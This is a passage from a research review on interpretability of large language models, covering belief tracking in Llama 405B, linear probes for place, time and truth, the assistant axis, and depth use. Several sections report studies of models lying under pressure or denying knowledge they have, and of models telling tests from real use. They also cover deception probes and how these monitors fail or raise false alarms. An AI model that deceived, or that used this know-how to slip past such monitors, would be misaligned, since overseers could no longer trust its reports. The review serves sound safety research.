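Prakash and colleagues repeated the main patching experiments on Llama 3.1 405B through the shared computing service NDIF, with 80 samples per experiment. They tested the ordering IDs in the story and the question, the address and payload at the drinks, the pointer and payload at the last token, and the visibility sentences. They conclude that both models use the same mechanism.

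Every patch in Llama 405B replaced the whole residual stream at the chosen tokens, because testing smaller subspaces would have taken too much computing power. It is therefore unknown whether the model stores its pointers in a few dozen dimensions. This doesn't weaken the beer experiment, because its logic is the same when the whole vector is replaced.

Eighty samples are enough to detect a strong effect. If a patch worked in all 80, we could be 95% confident that its true success rate was above 96%. For a patch that worked half the time, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points, so 80 samples are too few to detect small differences between the two models.

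Prakash and colleagues present their Llama 405B results as charts and don't state layer ranges or compare relative depth in the text. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the pointer is active from 43% to 65% of the way through the network, and the word arrives at 70%. If these proportions held in the larger model's 126 layers, the pointer would be active from about layer 54 to layer 82, and the word would arrive at about layer 88. The replication supports the claim that the same steps take place in both models, but the text gives no basis for saying that they occur at the same relative depth.

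The two Llamas come from the same developer and have the same basic design, so their agreement isn't very surprising. Qwen2.5 14B is a more independent check because it comes from another company and is 29 times smaller than Llama 405B. Prakash and colleagues ran the same set of experiments on it and found the same mechanism. The lookback mechanism therefore has support from two model families and three sizes, while Chinchilla's answer-letter circuit has no comparable study at a similar size. All three models are dense, so these experiments don't show whether mixture-of-experts or reasoning models work this way.

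### Do these stories test beliefs?

No character in CausalToM holds a false belief. Either Carla knows that the cup contains coffee because she filled it or saw someone fill it, or the answer is "unknown". In the Sally-Anne test, by contrast, Sally has a definite but false belief. A model could solve CausalToM by recording who filled which container and who saw it, without representing a belief that differs from the facts.

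The BigToM stories do include false beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues found similar stages when Llama 70B processed them. The pointer was active in almost the same layers as in CausalToM, and the word arrived after layer 59 instead of 56. Patching the visibility sentences worked up to layer 17, and patching the question worked after layer 26. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's structure didn't allow them to repeat every experiment.

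The pointer seemed to serve the same function in both datasets but occupied very different subspaces. A probe or steering direction built from restaurant stories might therefore fail on other text, even if the model follows the same steps. Prakash and colleagues leave the question of why the subspaces differ to future work.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) distinguishes a "value slot", which holds the content, from a "router", which selects whether the model answers from a character's belief or from reality. It also reports that the same slot can be reached without a lookback, apparently when the text states the belief outright. If this is correct, the lookback is one way a model works out a belief from events, and the choice between belief and reality happens elsewhere. The paper takes no position on whether such representations count as beliefs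 in a philosophical sense.

The models are also less reliable on longer stories. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, the two Llamas and Qwen2.5 14B could all answer questions when the story had no visibility sentences, but none could do so consistently when it did. This includes Llama 405B, which scored 97% on the two-character version.

### What earlier work had already found

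Part of the mechanism was known from simpler tasks. In a sentence such as "The cup is blue and the bowl is green", a model has to keep each object paired with its colour. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) summarises Feng and Steinhardt's finding that models attach a matching "binding ID" vector to an object and its attribute, and that these vectors lie in a small subspace that transfers from one task to another. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) then identified directions that encode the order of the pairs, and showed that changing an object's activations along these directions links it to a different attribute. The name "ordering ID" comes from their work.

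The transfer between tasks seems to conflict with the finding that the subspaces differ between CausalToM and BigToM. The two findings may be compatible, because Feng and Steinhardt studied the vectors at the objects and attributes, while Prakash and colleagues compared the pointer at the last token. A model could store order in one format at the tokens of the text and convert it to different formats when it answers different kinds of question. No experiment has tested this.

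A 2024 paper by Prakash and others examined how models track which item is in which box. According to their project page, the models relied mainly on position to pair boxes with contents, and one step resembled the answer lookback. The newer study shows models linking three items instead of two, gives evidence that separate copies serve as address and pointer, and demonstrates the mechanism in much larger models. Its findings also fit the "Nth item" signal in Chinchilla's answer-letter heads, since in both cases the last token holds something like a list position and attention uses it to find a word.

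Models may use more than order to retrieve such pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a later study of how models retrieve linked items from a text, also describes a "reflexive" mechanism. The CausalToM experiments would probably miss a minor second mechanism like this, because each story has only two items and order is always enough to identify the answer.

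## What can linear probes read from models of 70B parameters and more?

To trace belief tracking in Llama 405B, Prakash and colleagues had to rerun the model for every layer and set of tokens they patched. A linear probe needs only one run per text, because the researcher then works with the recorded activations alone. For a text of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ at a chosen layer, a common kind of probe averages over the tokens:

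$$p = \sigma\Big(b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j\Big)$$

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns a probe's score into a number between 0 and 1. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used probes to flag high-stakes conversations with Llama 3.3 70B. Besides averaging across tokens, it tried using the last token, the highest-scoring token and several weighted averages. Since the model computes its activations anyway, a probe can monitor it with almost no extra computation.

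Researchers often use logistic regression to find the direction $w$ that best separates the labelled examples. A simpler choice is the difference between the means of the positive and negative examples, $w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$.

### Is the information present, or does the model use it?

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, warn that people often take an accurate probe to show more than that the information is present. The activations may not have the shape a researcher attributes to them, the probe may have picked up a related concept, and the model's output may not depend on the direction it found. In three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, they decoded nearly every arithmetic concept they looked for, but the directions for different concepts overlapped substantially.

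Each of these worries calls for its own control:

| Possible problem | Control |
|---|---|
| Many directions would separate these examples | Compare the probe with random directions on the same data |
| The probe reads something that merely correlates with the concept | Test it on data where the correlation is absent or reversed |
| The model doesn't use the direction | Shift the activations along it and check whether the output changes |

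Classification accuracy alone doesn't show which direction to shift a model's activations in. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compared two ways of finding directions for types of medical error in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The directions differed considerably but classified the errors about equally well, with accuracies of 51.2% and 51.5%.

### Places, dates and true statements in Llama 2

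The Llama 2 models have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All three were trained on about 2 trillion tokens, so comparing them separates the effect of size from that of training data better than comparing the Chinchilla versions does.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names and headlines through these models and saved the activation at the last token of each. They then fitted a ridge regression, which predicts numbers instead of categories:

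$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The rows of $A$ are the activations, $Y$ contains the true coordinates or dates, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. The table gives $R^2$ on names not used to train the probe, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| What the probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
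| Location of places in the US | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

The results in every row improve with model size, and the more obscure material gains the most. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, which suggests that the models store this information linearly.

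But a probe could score well even if the model has no internal map and only records which country each place is in. The probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training examples and put every city at the centre of its country. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out whole countries, states or decades during training and tested the probe on them. For each name, they measured the share of other names that the probe placed closer to that name's true location than it placed the name itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For Llama 2 70B on the world map, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they left out the country being tested. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right direction relative to others, but not in the right place.

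Size did not help on this stricter test for the world map, where the 7-billion-parameter model's error was 0.170 and the 13-billion-parameter model's was 0.156. It did help for dates, as the error for headlines from a left-out year fell from 0.264 in the smallest model to 0.200 in the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark consider the held-out results weak evidence that the models have learned coordinates of their own. The probes couldn't show that the model uses the information, so Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for individual neurons that track place or time and tested them with basic interventions.

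Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied whether the same three models represent simple statements as true or false. Their datasets include statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", the same statements with "not" added, statements about Spanish vocabulary, and comparisons of numbers. Marks and Tegmark first used patching to find where the models hold this information. Llama 2 13B held it mostly at the end of the statement, including the full stop, while Llama 2 70B followed this pattern less consistently.

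The clearest change with model size appeared in statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7-billion-parameter model, their activations clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13-billion model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller". In the 70-billion model, they separated along the same direction for both. Probes trained on these comparisons classified the Spanish vocabulary statements as true or false with over 95% accuracy in both the 13- and 70-billion models.

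Since true sentences are often more probable than false ones, Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on text that is neither true nor false but ends in a likely or an unlikely word. On some datasets, these probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones, especially where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. For example, the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. The truth probes therefore detect something other than how likely a sentence is.

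For the causal test, they shifted the activations of statements about Spanish vocabulary along each direction and recorded whether the model changed its verdict. In the table, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels a false statement as true with as much confidence as a true one, or the reverse.

| Training data and method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
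|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities, difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities with negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities with negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

At 13 billion parameters, logistic regression found directions that classified well, but shifting activations along them barely changed the model's answers. At 70 billion, these interventions worked nearly as well as those using the difference of means. The direction in the last row comes from text without a truth value and classifies truth poorly, yet shifting activations along it still turned many "false" verdicts into "true". This may be because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 on Spanish vocabulary. A successful intervention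 therefore shows that the output depends on a direction, but not that the direction represents truth.

Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" because their statements are uncontroversial. In later models, a truth direction can be read with fewer than 70 billion parameters. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes work by Bürger and colleagues in which a classifier reached 94% accuracy on Llama 3 8B.

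### Calculation and reasoning in the same models

In *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) also called their tests of Llama 2 "probing", but they trained no classifier. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and counted an answer as correct if the model assigned the right option a higher log-probability than every wrong one.

| Task | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
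| Completing facts | 57.9% | 57.9% | 58.7% |
| Arithmetic with whole numbers | 67.9% | 70.6% | 70.8% |
| Arithmetic with decimals | 52.5% | 52.6% | 52.9% |
| Maths word problems, wrong options with calculation errors | 28.7% | 30.2% | 48.3% |
| Maths word problems, wrong options with reasoning errors | 47.0% | 46.6% | 51.9% |
| Logical reasoning | 20.0% | 23.7% | 26.4% |
| Truthfulness (one correct option) | 28.6% | 29.1% | 37.3% |

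Chen and colleagues conclude that size improves reasoning and truthfulness but adds little factual knowledge or arithmetic skill. The logic scores don't support the claim about reasoning. The logic questions have four options, so guessing gives 25% on average, and a score of 26.4% on 500 questions could easily be luck.

The jump to 48.3% on word problems is too large to be chance, but the wrong options there came from a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. The smaller models may have been especially likely to choose those options, since they scored below the roughly one third expected from guessing. The arithmetic averages also hide changes in individual operations. On whole numbers of five or six digits, the score for multiplication rose from 53% to 77% between the smallest and the largest model, while the score for division fell from 30.5% to 23%.

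The flat result for facts is consistent with the better maps in larger models, because Gurnee and Tegmark measured what a trained probe could extract, while Chen and colleagues measured which answer the model ranked highest.

### Deception probes on Llama 3.3 70B

A lie detector that reads activations could catch a lie that can't be detected from the text. The standard training data are instruction pairs, in which the same statement follows an instruction to be honest in one version and an instruction to deceive in the other. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such pairs in their 2025 study of deception probes. One failure in the 2025 study was that the probes also reacted to scenarios that were merely related to deception.

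Instruction pairs are an easy test for probes. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes on four Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, all scored above 0.98 AUROC within the first fifth of the layers. (AUROC, also called AUC, is a ranking measure on which guessing scores 0.5.) Such high scores in such early layers suggest that the probes may only be detecting which instruction the model received.

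Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, is much harder. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models wrote themselves. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie, which excludes honest mistakes. Al Zami and colleagues tested probes on five of its settings for Llama 3.3 70B. One is a scenario about insider trading. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes the other four:

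- **Instructed deception:** the model follows an instruction to deceive and gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.
- **Convincing game:** it claims the opposite of its established description of itself.
- **Harm-pressure choice:** it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions.
- **Harm-pressure knowledge report:** a user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing an answer that it knows.

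Probes trained on one dataset transferred badly to the others. When Al Zami and colleagues trained probes on each of the five settings and on the instruction pairs, the average AUROC was 0.983 on the training setting and 0.732 on the others. In 6 of the 30 transfer tests, the probe did worse than chance, meaning it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

A high AUROC can be misleading, as the knowledge-report setting shows. There, a probe trained on instruction pairs had an AUROC of 0.109 at layer 20 and 0.936 at layer 40. But the layer-40 probe flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. This can happen because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, which was set here on different text.

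The AUROC of 0.936 isn't strong evidence of lie detection either. Of the 139 lies, 125 are denials of knowledge, while most honest answers in this setting are not. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. Even random directions can reach 0.926, presumably because many of them separate denials from other answers.

Al Zami and colleagues therefore selected 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all consist of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." The probe scored 0.779 on these, above the upper limit of 0.733 for random directions. The probe seems to detect something beyond the wording, but the lies and the honest answers respond to different questions, so it may be detecting the topic.

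They also tried building detectors without labelled lies. For one detector, they had the model play honest and deceptive characters, then subtracted the average activation for the honest roles from the average for the deceptive ones. For another, they used 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, wrote the same denial into its reply each time, and took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The table compares these detectors at layer 40. For the last column, they set each threshold so that it flags 1% of the honest answers in the same dataset.

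| Detector on Llama 3.3 70B | Mean AUROC over five settings | Lies caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instruction pairs | 0.778 | 32% |
| Role-play direction | 0.899 | 47% |
| Knowledge direction | 0.825 | 21% |
| Sum of the role-play and knowledge directions | 0.906 | 38% |

The role-play direction has the best detection rate, but it may not represent deception. On the identical sentences, it scored 0.721, which is within the range of scores for random directions. A direction built from sycophantic, non-deceptive roles transferred better than the role-play direction when the knowledge-report setting was excluded (0.936 against 0.917).

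A small steering test used 27 role-play scenarios in which Llama 70B had a reason to hide an unfavourable fact. Adding the role-play direction reduced how often the model disclosed the fact from 48% to 20%, though its answers also took on the manner of the deceptive characters. Adding the standard deception probe's direction had no clear effect on disclosure (−9 percentage points, with an interval from −22 to +4). On this limited evidence, the signal that the standard probe reads has little influence on whether the model conceals something.

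The probes detect some lies better than others. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.971 on a UK AI Security Institute dataset of 1,730 lies and 498 honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. But on insider trading, it ranked honest answers above lies.

Probe results also differ between large models. On Qwen2.5 72B, the role-play direction averaged only 0.441 at the middle layer, while on Gemma 3 27B it reached 0.900. It did much better at a later layer of Qwen, but Al Zami and colleagues found that layer only by looking through the results. So neither model size nor relative layer depth predicts whether such a detector will work.

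### What a 1% false-positive rate means when lies are rare

A probe that detects 32% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate will mostly flag honest replies when lies are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 replies, of which 100 are lies. The probe catches 32 of the lies and also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies, so only 32 of the 1,031 flagged replies, about 3%, are lies.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of all replies are lies, the detector catches a share $t$ of them, and it flags a share $f$ of the honest replies, then

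$$\text{share of flags that are lies} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi = 0.001$ and $f = 0.01$, only 9% of a detector's flags would be real lies even if it caught every lie. With $t = 0.32$, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.03% for half of the flags to be real lies. If $f$ stayed at 0.01 but one reply in ten were a lie, 78% of the same probe's flags would be real lies. Many test sets are closer to this higher share of lies. In the UK institute's set, lies outnumber honest answers by more than three to one.

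The probe can still serve as a first filter. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* combines probes with slower classifiers that need more compute. In this example, the slower classifier would have to check only the replies that the probe flags, about 1% of the total, but it would not catch the 68 lies that the probe missed.

A probe with a high AUROC can still have this problem. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe on the smaller model GLM-4.7-Flash had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified statements by AI agents. It caught 56.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%.

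### The assistant axis

The role-play detector builds on the idea that a model's current character can be detected in its activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 2 27B. Each model answered 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, with different system prompts. After another language model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, the researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main directions along which the averages differ.

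In all three models, the strongest direction runs from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The models' default behaviour is close to the reviewer and consultant end. The roles' positions along this direction are almost identical across the models, with correlations above 0.92. The weaker directions are less consistent.

The **assistant axis** is a difference of means, so no classifier is involved:

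$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \bar h_r$$

Here $\bar h_{\text{default}}$ is the average activation when the model answers as itself, and $\bar h_r$ is the average for role $r$. The axis closely resembles the strongest direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Steering shows that this direction affects behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed the models away from the assistant end, they more often claimed to be someone else, and Llama 70B did so most readily. Pushing towards the assistant end made the models less likely to comply when a prompt told them to play a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers in 65–88% of cases, depending on the model. (Other researchers have connected the refusal of harmful requests to a linear direction as well, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) lists under the name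 "safety".)

The axis seems to form before a model is trained as an assistant. Lu and colleagues extracted it from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B and added it to the base versions, which only continue text. The text they produced then more often described the speaker as a therapist, a consultant or another helpful person.

Position along the axis also changes during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for help with code or writing, and drifted away when users discussed emotional problems or asked the models about their own nature. The latest user message predicted the model's position fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77. Positions further from the assistant end correlated with more harmful answers on the next turn, with coefficients of 0.39 to 0.52. The correlation is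 only moderate because distance from the assistant end doesn't determine which other persona the model adopts. For example, the "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far away, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues corrected the activations only when they fell below a threshold $\tau$:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\; 0)$$

With $v$ scaled to length 1, an activation whose projection is 3 when $\tau$ is 5 gets $2v$ added, which raises the projection to 5. An activation with a projection of 6 stays as it is. The researchers applied this to layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 70B and to 8 of 64 layers in Qwen. Harmful answers to the role-play prompts fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on four benchmarks for instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose the layers and the threshold after comparing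 many settings on these tests, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

The axis found in Llama 70B also appears in the two smaller models, so it doesn't require 70 billion parameters. Because the three models come from different developers, the study can't show whether the axis gets stronger with size.

### Evaluation awareness, and the missing probes on Llama 405B

If a model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in tests may be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) trains probes to distinguish the two in four model families, and reports that the signal grows with model size following a power law.

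*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) built its directions for 11 models from 203 pairs of test and deployment prompts. The depth of the signal shifted with model size in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families but not in Llama 3.2, which has only two sizes to compare. The paper defines evaluation awareness as information that distinguishes the two kinds of context, so a probe could succeed by recognising the style of exam questions. Probes might also work better on larger models because those models represent text better in general, as with places and dates.

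No linear-probe study of truthfulness, evaluation awareness or answer correctness seems to have appeared for Llama 3.1 405B. NDIF invited researchers to apply to its 405B pilot programme by the end of 2024 (NDIF, 2025), but no probing results from it have been found. The available work on this model's internals uses interventions, such as patching to study belief tracking, and concept injection in *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*. Claims about what linear probes can read from dense models larger than 72 billion parameters are therefore still extrapolations. Compute is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since the vLLM-Lens developers ran lie-detection probes on a trillion-parameter model in minutes.

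## Do larger models use their extra layers for new kinds of computation?

A language model completing "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" in a single pass has to look up the performer, John Lennon, before it can look up his spouse, Yoko Ono, unless it has learned the combined fact directly. Each lookup takes some layers, and a layer can only use what earlier layers have produced. Depth therefore limits how many steps a model can take in sequence before it outputs a token.

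Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, the 70B version has 80 and the 405B version has 126. The larger models could use their extra layers to perform more steps in sequence, which would let them answer questions that require four or five linked facts. They could also spread the same steps over more layers, with each layer making a smaller change.

The answer matters to anyone who extrapolates from small models. If a larger model only spreads the same steps over more layers, a mechanism at layer 16 of a 32-layer model should have a counterpart near layer 40 of an 80-layer model. If the extra layers perform new steps, the larger model will contain mechanisms that no small model has.

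### How much the later layers contribute

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), Csordás, Manning and Potts ran four tests of these possibilities, mostly through the shared service NDIF. Their main model was Llama 3.1 70B. For the first test, they gave models school maths problems and measured how much each layer changes the residual stream $h$, relative to its length:

$$\frac{\|h_{\ell}-h_{\ell-1}\|}{\|h_{\ell-1}\|}$$

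In Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B, this ratio drops sharply near the middle of the network. Apart from the last few layers, the second half changes the residual stream much less than the first half. The Qwen 3 models fit the pattern less well. The later layers of the 14B version keep contributing, and all layers of the 32B version contribute, the early ones less than the late ones.

A small change can still be important, so in a second test Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer while the model processed the first part of a text, then measured how much the outputs of later layers changed at later tokens. In all three Llamas, skipping a layer in the second half of the model had much less effect than skipping one in the first half. Llama 70B's prediction at the current token did depend on the late layers, but its predictions at later tokens hardly did. They conclude that the second half of the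 layers mostly refines the probabilities of the next token and computes little that the model uses afterwards.

Part of this result follows from the architecture, because a late layer's output can reach later tokens only through the few layers above it. "Refining" may also be too narrow a description. In the belief-tracking stories, Llama 70B looks up the answer between layers 52 and 56 of 80, in the second half of the model. In the skipping test, this lookup and a small adjustment of probabilities would both appear as effects on the current prediction.

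Qwen 3 32B was again an exception. Until about layer 40 of 64, its layers did not seem to depend on each other's results from earlier tokens. A single layer around that point then combined most of the information.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

If models used depth for extra steps, a question with four links should rely on later layers than a question with two. For their third test, Csordás and colleagues calculated a **depth score**, the average layer number weighted by each layer's importance $e_\ell$:

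$$d = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, e_\ell}{\sum_\ell e_\ell}$$

In a model with four layers of importance 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2, and reversing the importances raises it to 3. The researchers again measured importance by skipping layers, using factual questions with a known number of links and maths problems of graded difficulty, with 20 examples for each level. The score did not rise with difficulty in Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, or in the three Qwen 3 models tested. Llama 405B was included only in the first two tests.

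Most words in an answer are easy to predict, so averaging over the whole answer could hide an effect. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using questions with one-token answers. The researchers gave models short family stories and asked for the relationship between two people, which required combining two to ten stated relationships. To track the answer across layers, they used the **logit lens**, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers.

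In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. But in Llama 3.1 8B, two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters and Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for the easy ones. Curth and colleagues describe this as limited evidence that models adapt their depth to the task. The largest model they tested has 14 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the effect grows in a model with 80 layers. The stories also state every fact the model needs, whereas the question about "Imagine" requires it to recall both facts from its weights.

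### Predicting a deep model from a shallow one

The fourth test compared two models directly. Csordás and colleagues ran Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48, on the same text. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map $f$ to predict the larger model's activations from the smaller model's, and measured the relative error:

$$\frac{\|h^{14B}_{\ell} - f_{\ell m}(h^{1.5B}_{m})\|}{\|h^{14B}_{\ell}\|}$$

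Layers at the same relative depth in the smaller and larger models predicted each other best. This suggests that the larger model spread the same kinds of computation over more layers, since layers that did something new should have been hard to predict from any layer of the smaller model.

This is the most direct evidence for stretching, but it comes from a single pair of models, both far smaller than 70 billion parameters. Csordás and colleagues list this as a limitation. They chose small models so that both would fit on one GPU, and training the 1,344 maps still took 80 GPU-days. The same test on Llama 3.1 8B and 70B would need 2,560 maps between much wider layers. The average error could also be low even if the deeper model performs a new computation on rare, difficult tokens.

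*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) covered more model sizes with a simpler measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang looked for the layer after which the model mostly strengthens what is already in the residual stream, instead of removing or replacing it. The table gives the position of that layer as a share of the network's depth.

| Qwen 2.5 base model | Layers | HellaSwag (common sense) | GSM8K (school maths) | AIME 2024 (competition maths) |
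|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (maths version) | 28 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 7B (maths version) | 28 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that this share stays about the same as models grow and doesn't depend on task difficulty. The table supports this only roughly. The 32B model has the highest share in every column, and the 14B and 32B models have a slightly higher share for maths than for common sense. But their share is no higher for competition problems than for school problems, which are far easier. Hu and colleagues also warn that their measures are somewhat unstable, especially two other measures based on the logit lens.

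### Lennon first, then Ono

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 2 models, including the 70-billion-parameter version, answer two-step factual questions. They tested each step separately, using 45,595 questions of 52 types.

For the first step, they measured how strongly the model recalls the intermediate answer. In the "Imagine" question, this means applying the logit lens at the end of "the performer of 'Imagine'" and reading the probability of the first token of Lennon's name. They then replaced the song with one by someone else, or "performer" with another relation, and checked whether the probability was higher in the original question.

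To test the second step, they shifted the activation slightly in the direction that raises the probability of Lennon's name. If the model uses Lennon to find Ono, its output should move closer to its output for "The spouse of John Lennon is". The table shows how often each test succeeded at each model's best layer; guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
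| First step, compared with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First step, compared with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second step | 64% | 65% | 61% |

The largest model recalls Lennon more reliably but is no better at using that information. Yang and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding by Press and others that, among questions for which a model knows both facts, the share it gets wrong does not fall as models grow. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this gap as persistent.

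However, the second test may underrate the 70B model. It changes only one layer at a time, so if a deeper model spreads the second step over more layers, changing any single layer will have less effect. The averages also hide large differences between types of question. When the comparison was with another song, or the equivalent in other types of question, Llama 2 70B showed strong evidence of both steps for 12 of the 52 types, and the 7B version for seven.

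A model can also answer correctly without taking two steps. Texts about "Imagine" often mention Yoko Ono, so the model may associate her with the song directly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training (*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*).

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, filtered their questions differently, dropping any that the model could still answer without the song title or without the word "performer". They then located each step with a method called Patchscopes, which copies an activation into a different prompt that asks the model to describe an entity. If the model writes about John Lennon, the activation contained information about him in a form the model can use. The table gives the average layer at which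 each event first occurred, across the questions the model answered correctly.

| Event | Llama 3 8B (32 layers) | Llama 3 70B (80 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| "John Lennon" is readable at the end of "the performer of 'Imagine'" | 8.9 (28% of depth) | 27.1 (34%) |
| "Yoko Ono" is readable at the last token | 13.5 (42%) | 30.7 (38%) |
| The output of an MLP ranks the answer first | 27.8 (87%) | 68.0 (85%) |

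The relative depths are similar in the two models, as stretching predicts. The order of events also fits the results of Csordás and colleagues, because the answer is readable in the first half of the network and MLPs promote it to the output much later.

The interval between the two lookups averages 4.6 layers in the 8B model and 3.6 in the 70B model. If it had stretched in proportion to the model's depth, it would be 11.5 layers in the 70B model. This is weak evidence against stretching, because Patchscopes detected the result of the first lookup (such as Lennon) in only 46% of the smaller model's correct cases and 63% of the larger one's, so the averages come from different sets of questions. The method may also place a lookup at too early a layer, because the copied activation passes through further layers in the new prompt, and these could finish a lookup that the model had only begun.

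When the models knew both facts but got the combined question wrong, Lennon tended to appear later, at layer 11.9 in the 8B model and 29.2 in the 70B model. Biran and colleagues suspected that the second lookup then starts too late, in layers where the fact about Lennon's marriage is no longer available. They tested this with "back-patching", which means taking an activation from a later layer, inserting it into an earlier layer at the same token, and letting the model continue from there. The model can then process the later activation with its earlier layers.

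At least one such patch at the end of "the performer of 'Imagine'", or the equivalent phrase in other questions, produced the right answer for 57% of the questions that Llama 3 70B had got wrong and 39% of those that Llama 3 8B had got wrong. Patches at the last token gave 58% for the 70B model and 47% for the 8B model. These are upper limits for a practical method, because Biran and colleagues counted a question as fixed if any combination of layers worked. An 80-layer model offers about 3,200 combinations and a 32-layer model about 500, which may explain some of the difference between the two models. Still, the result suggests that the larger model often has the knowledge it needs but fails because the second lookup comes too late, even with 80 layers.

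The most controlled test of two-step recall, *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), trained models including Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o on invented facts to rule out shortcuts. The models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one of the two was real.

### Why models might leave depth unused

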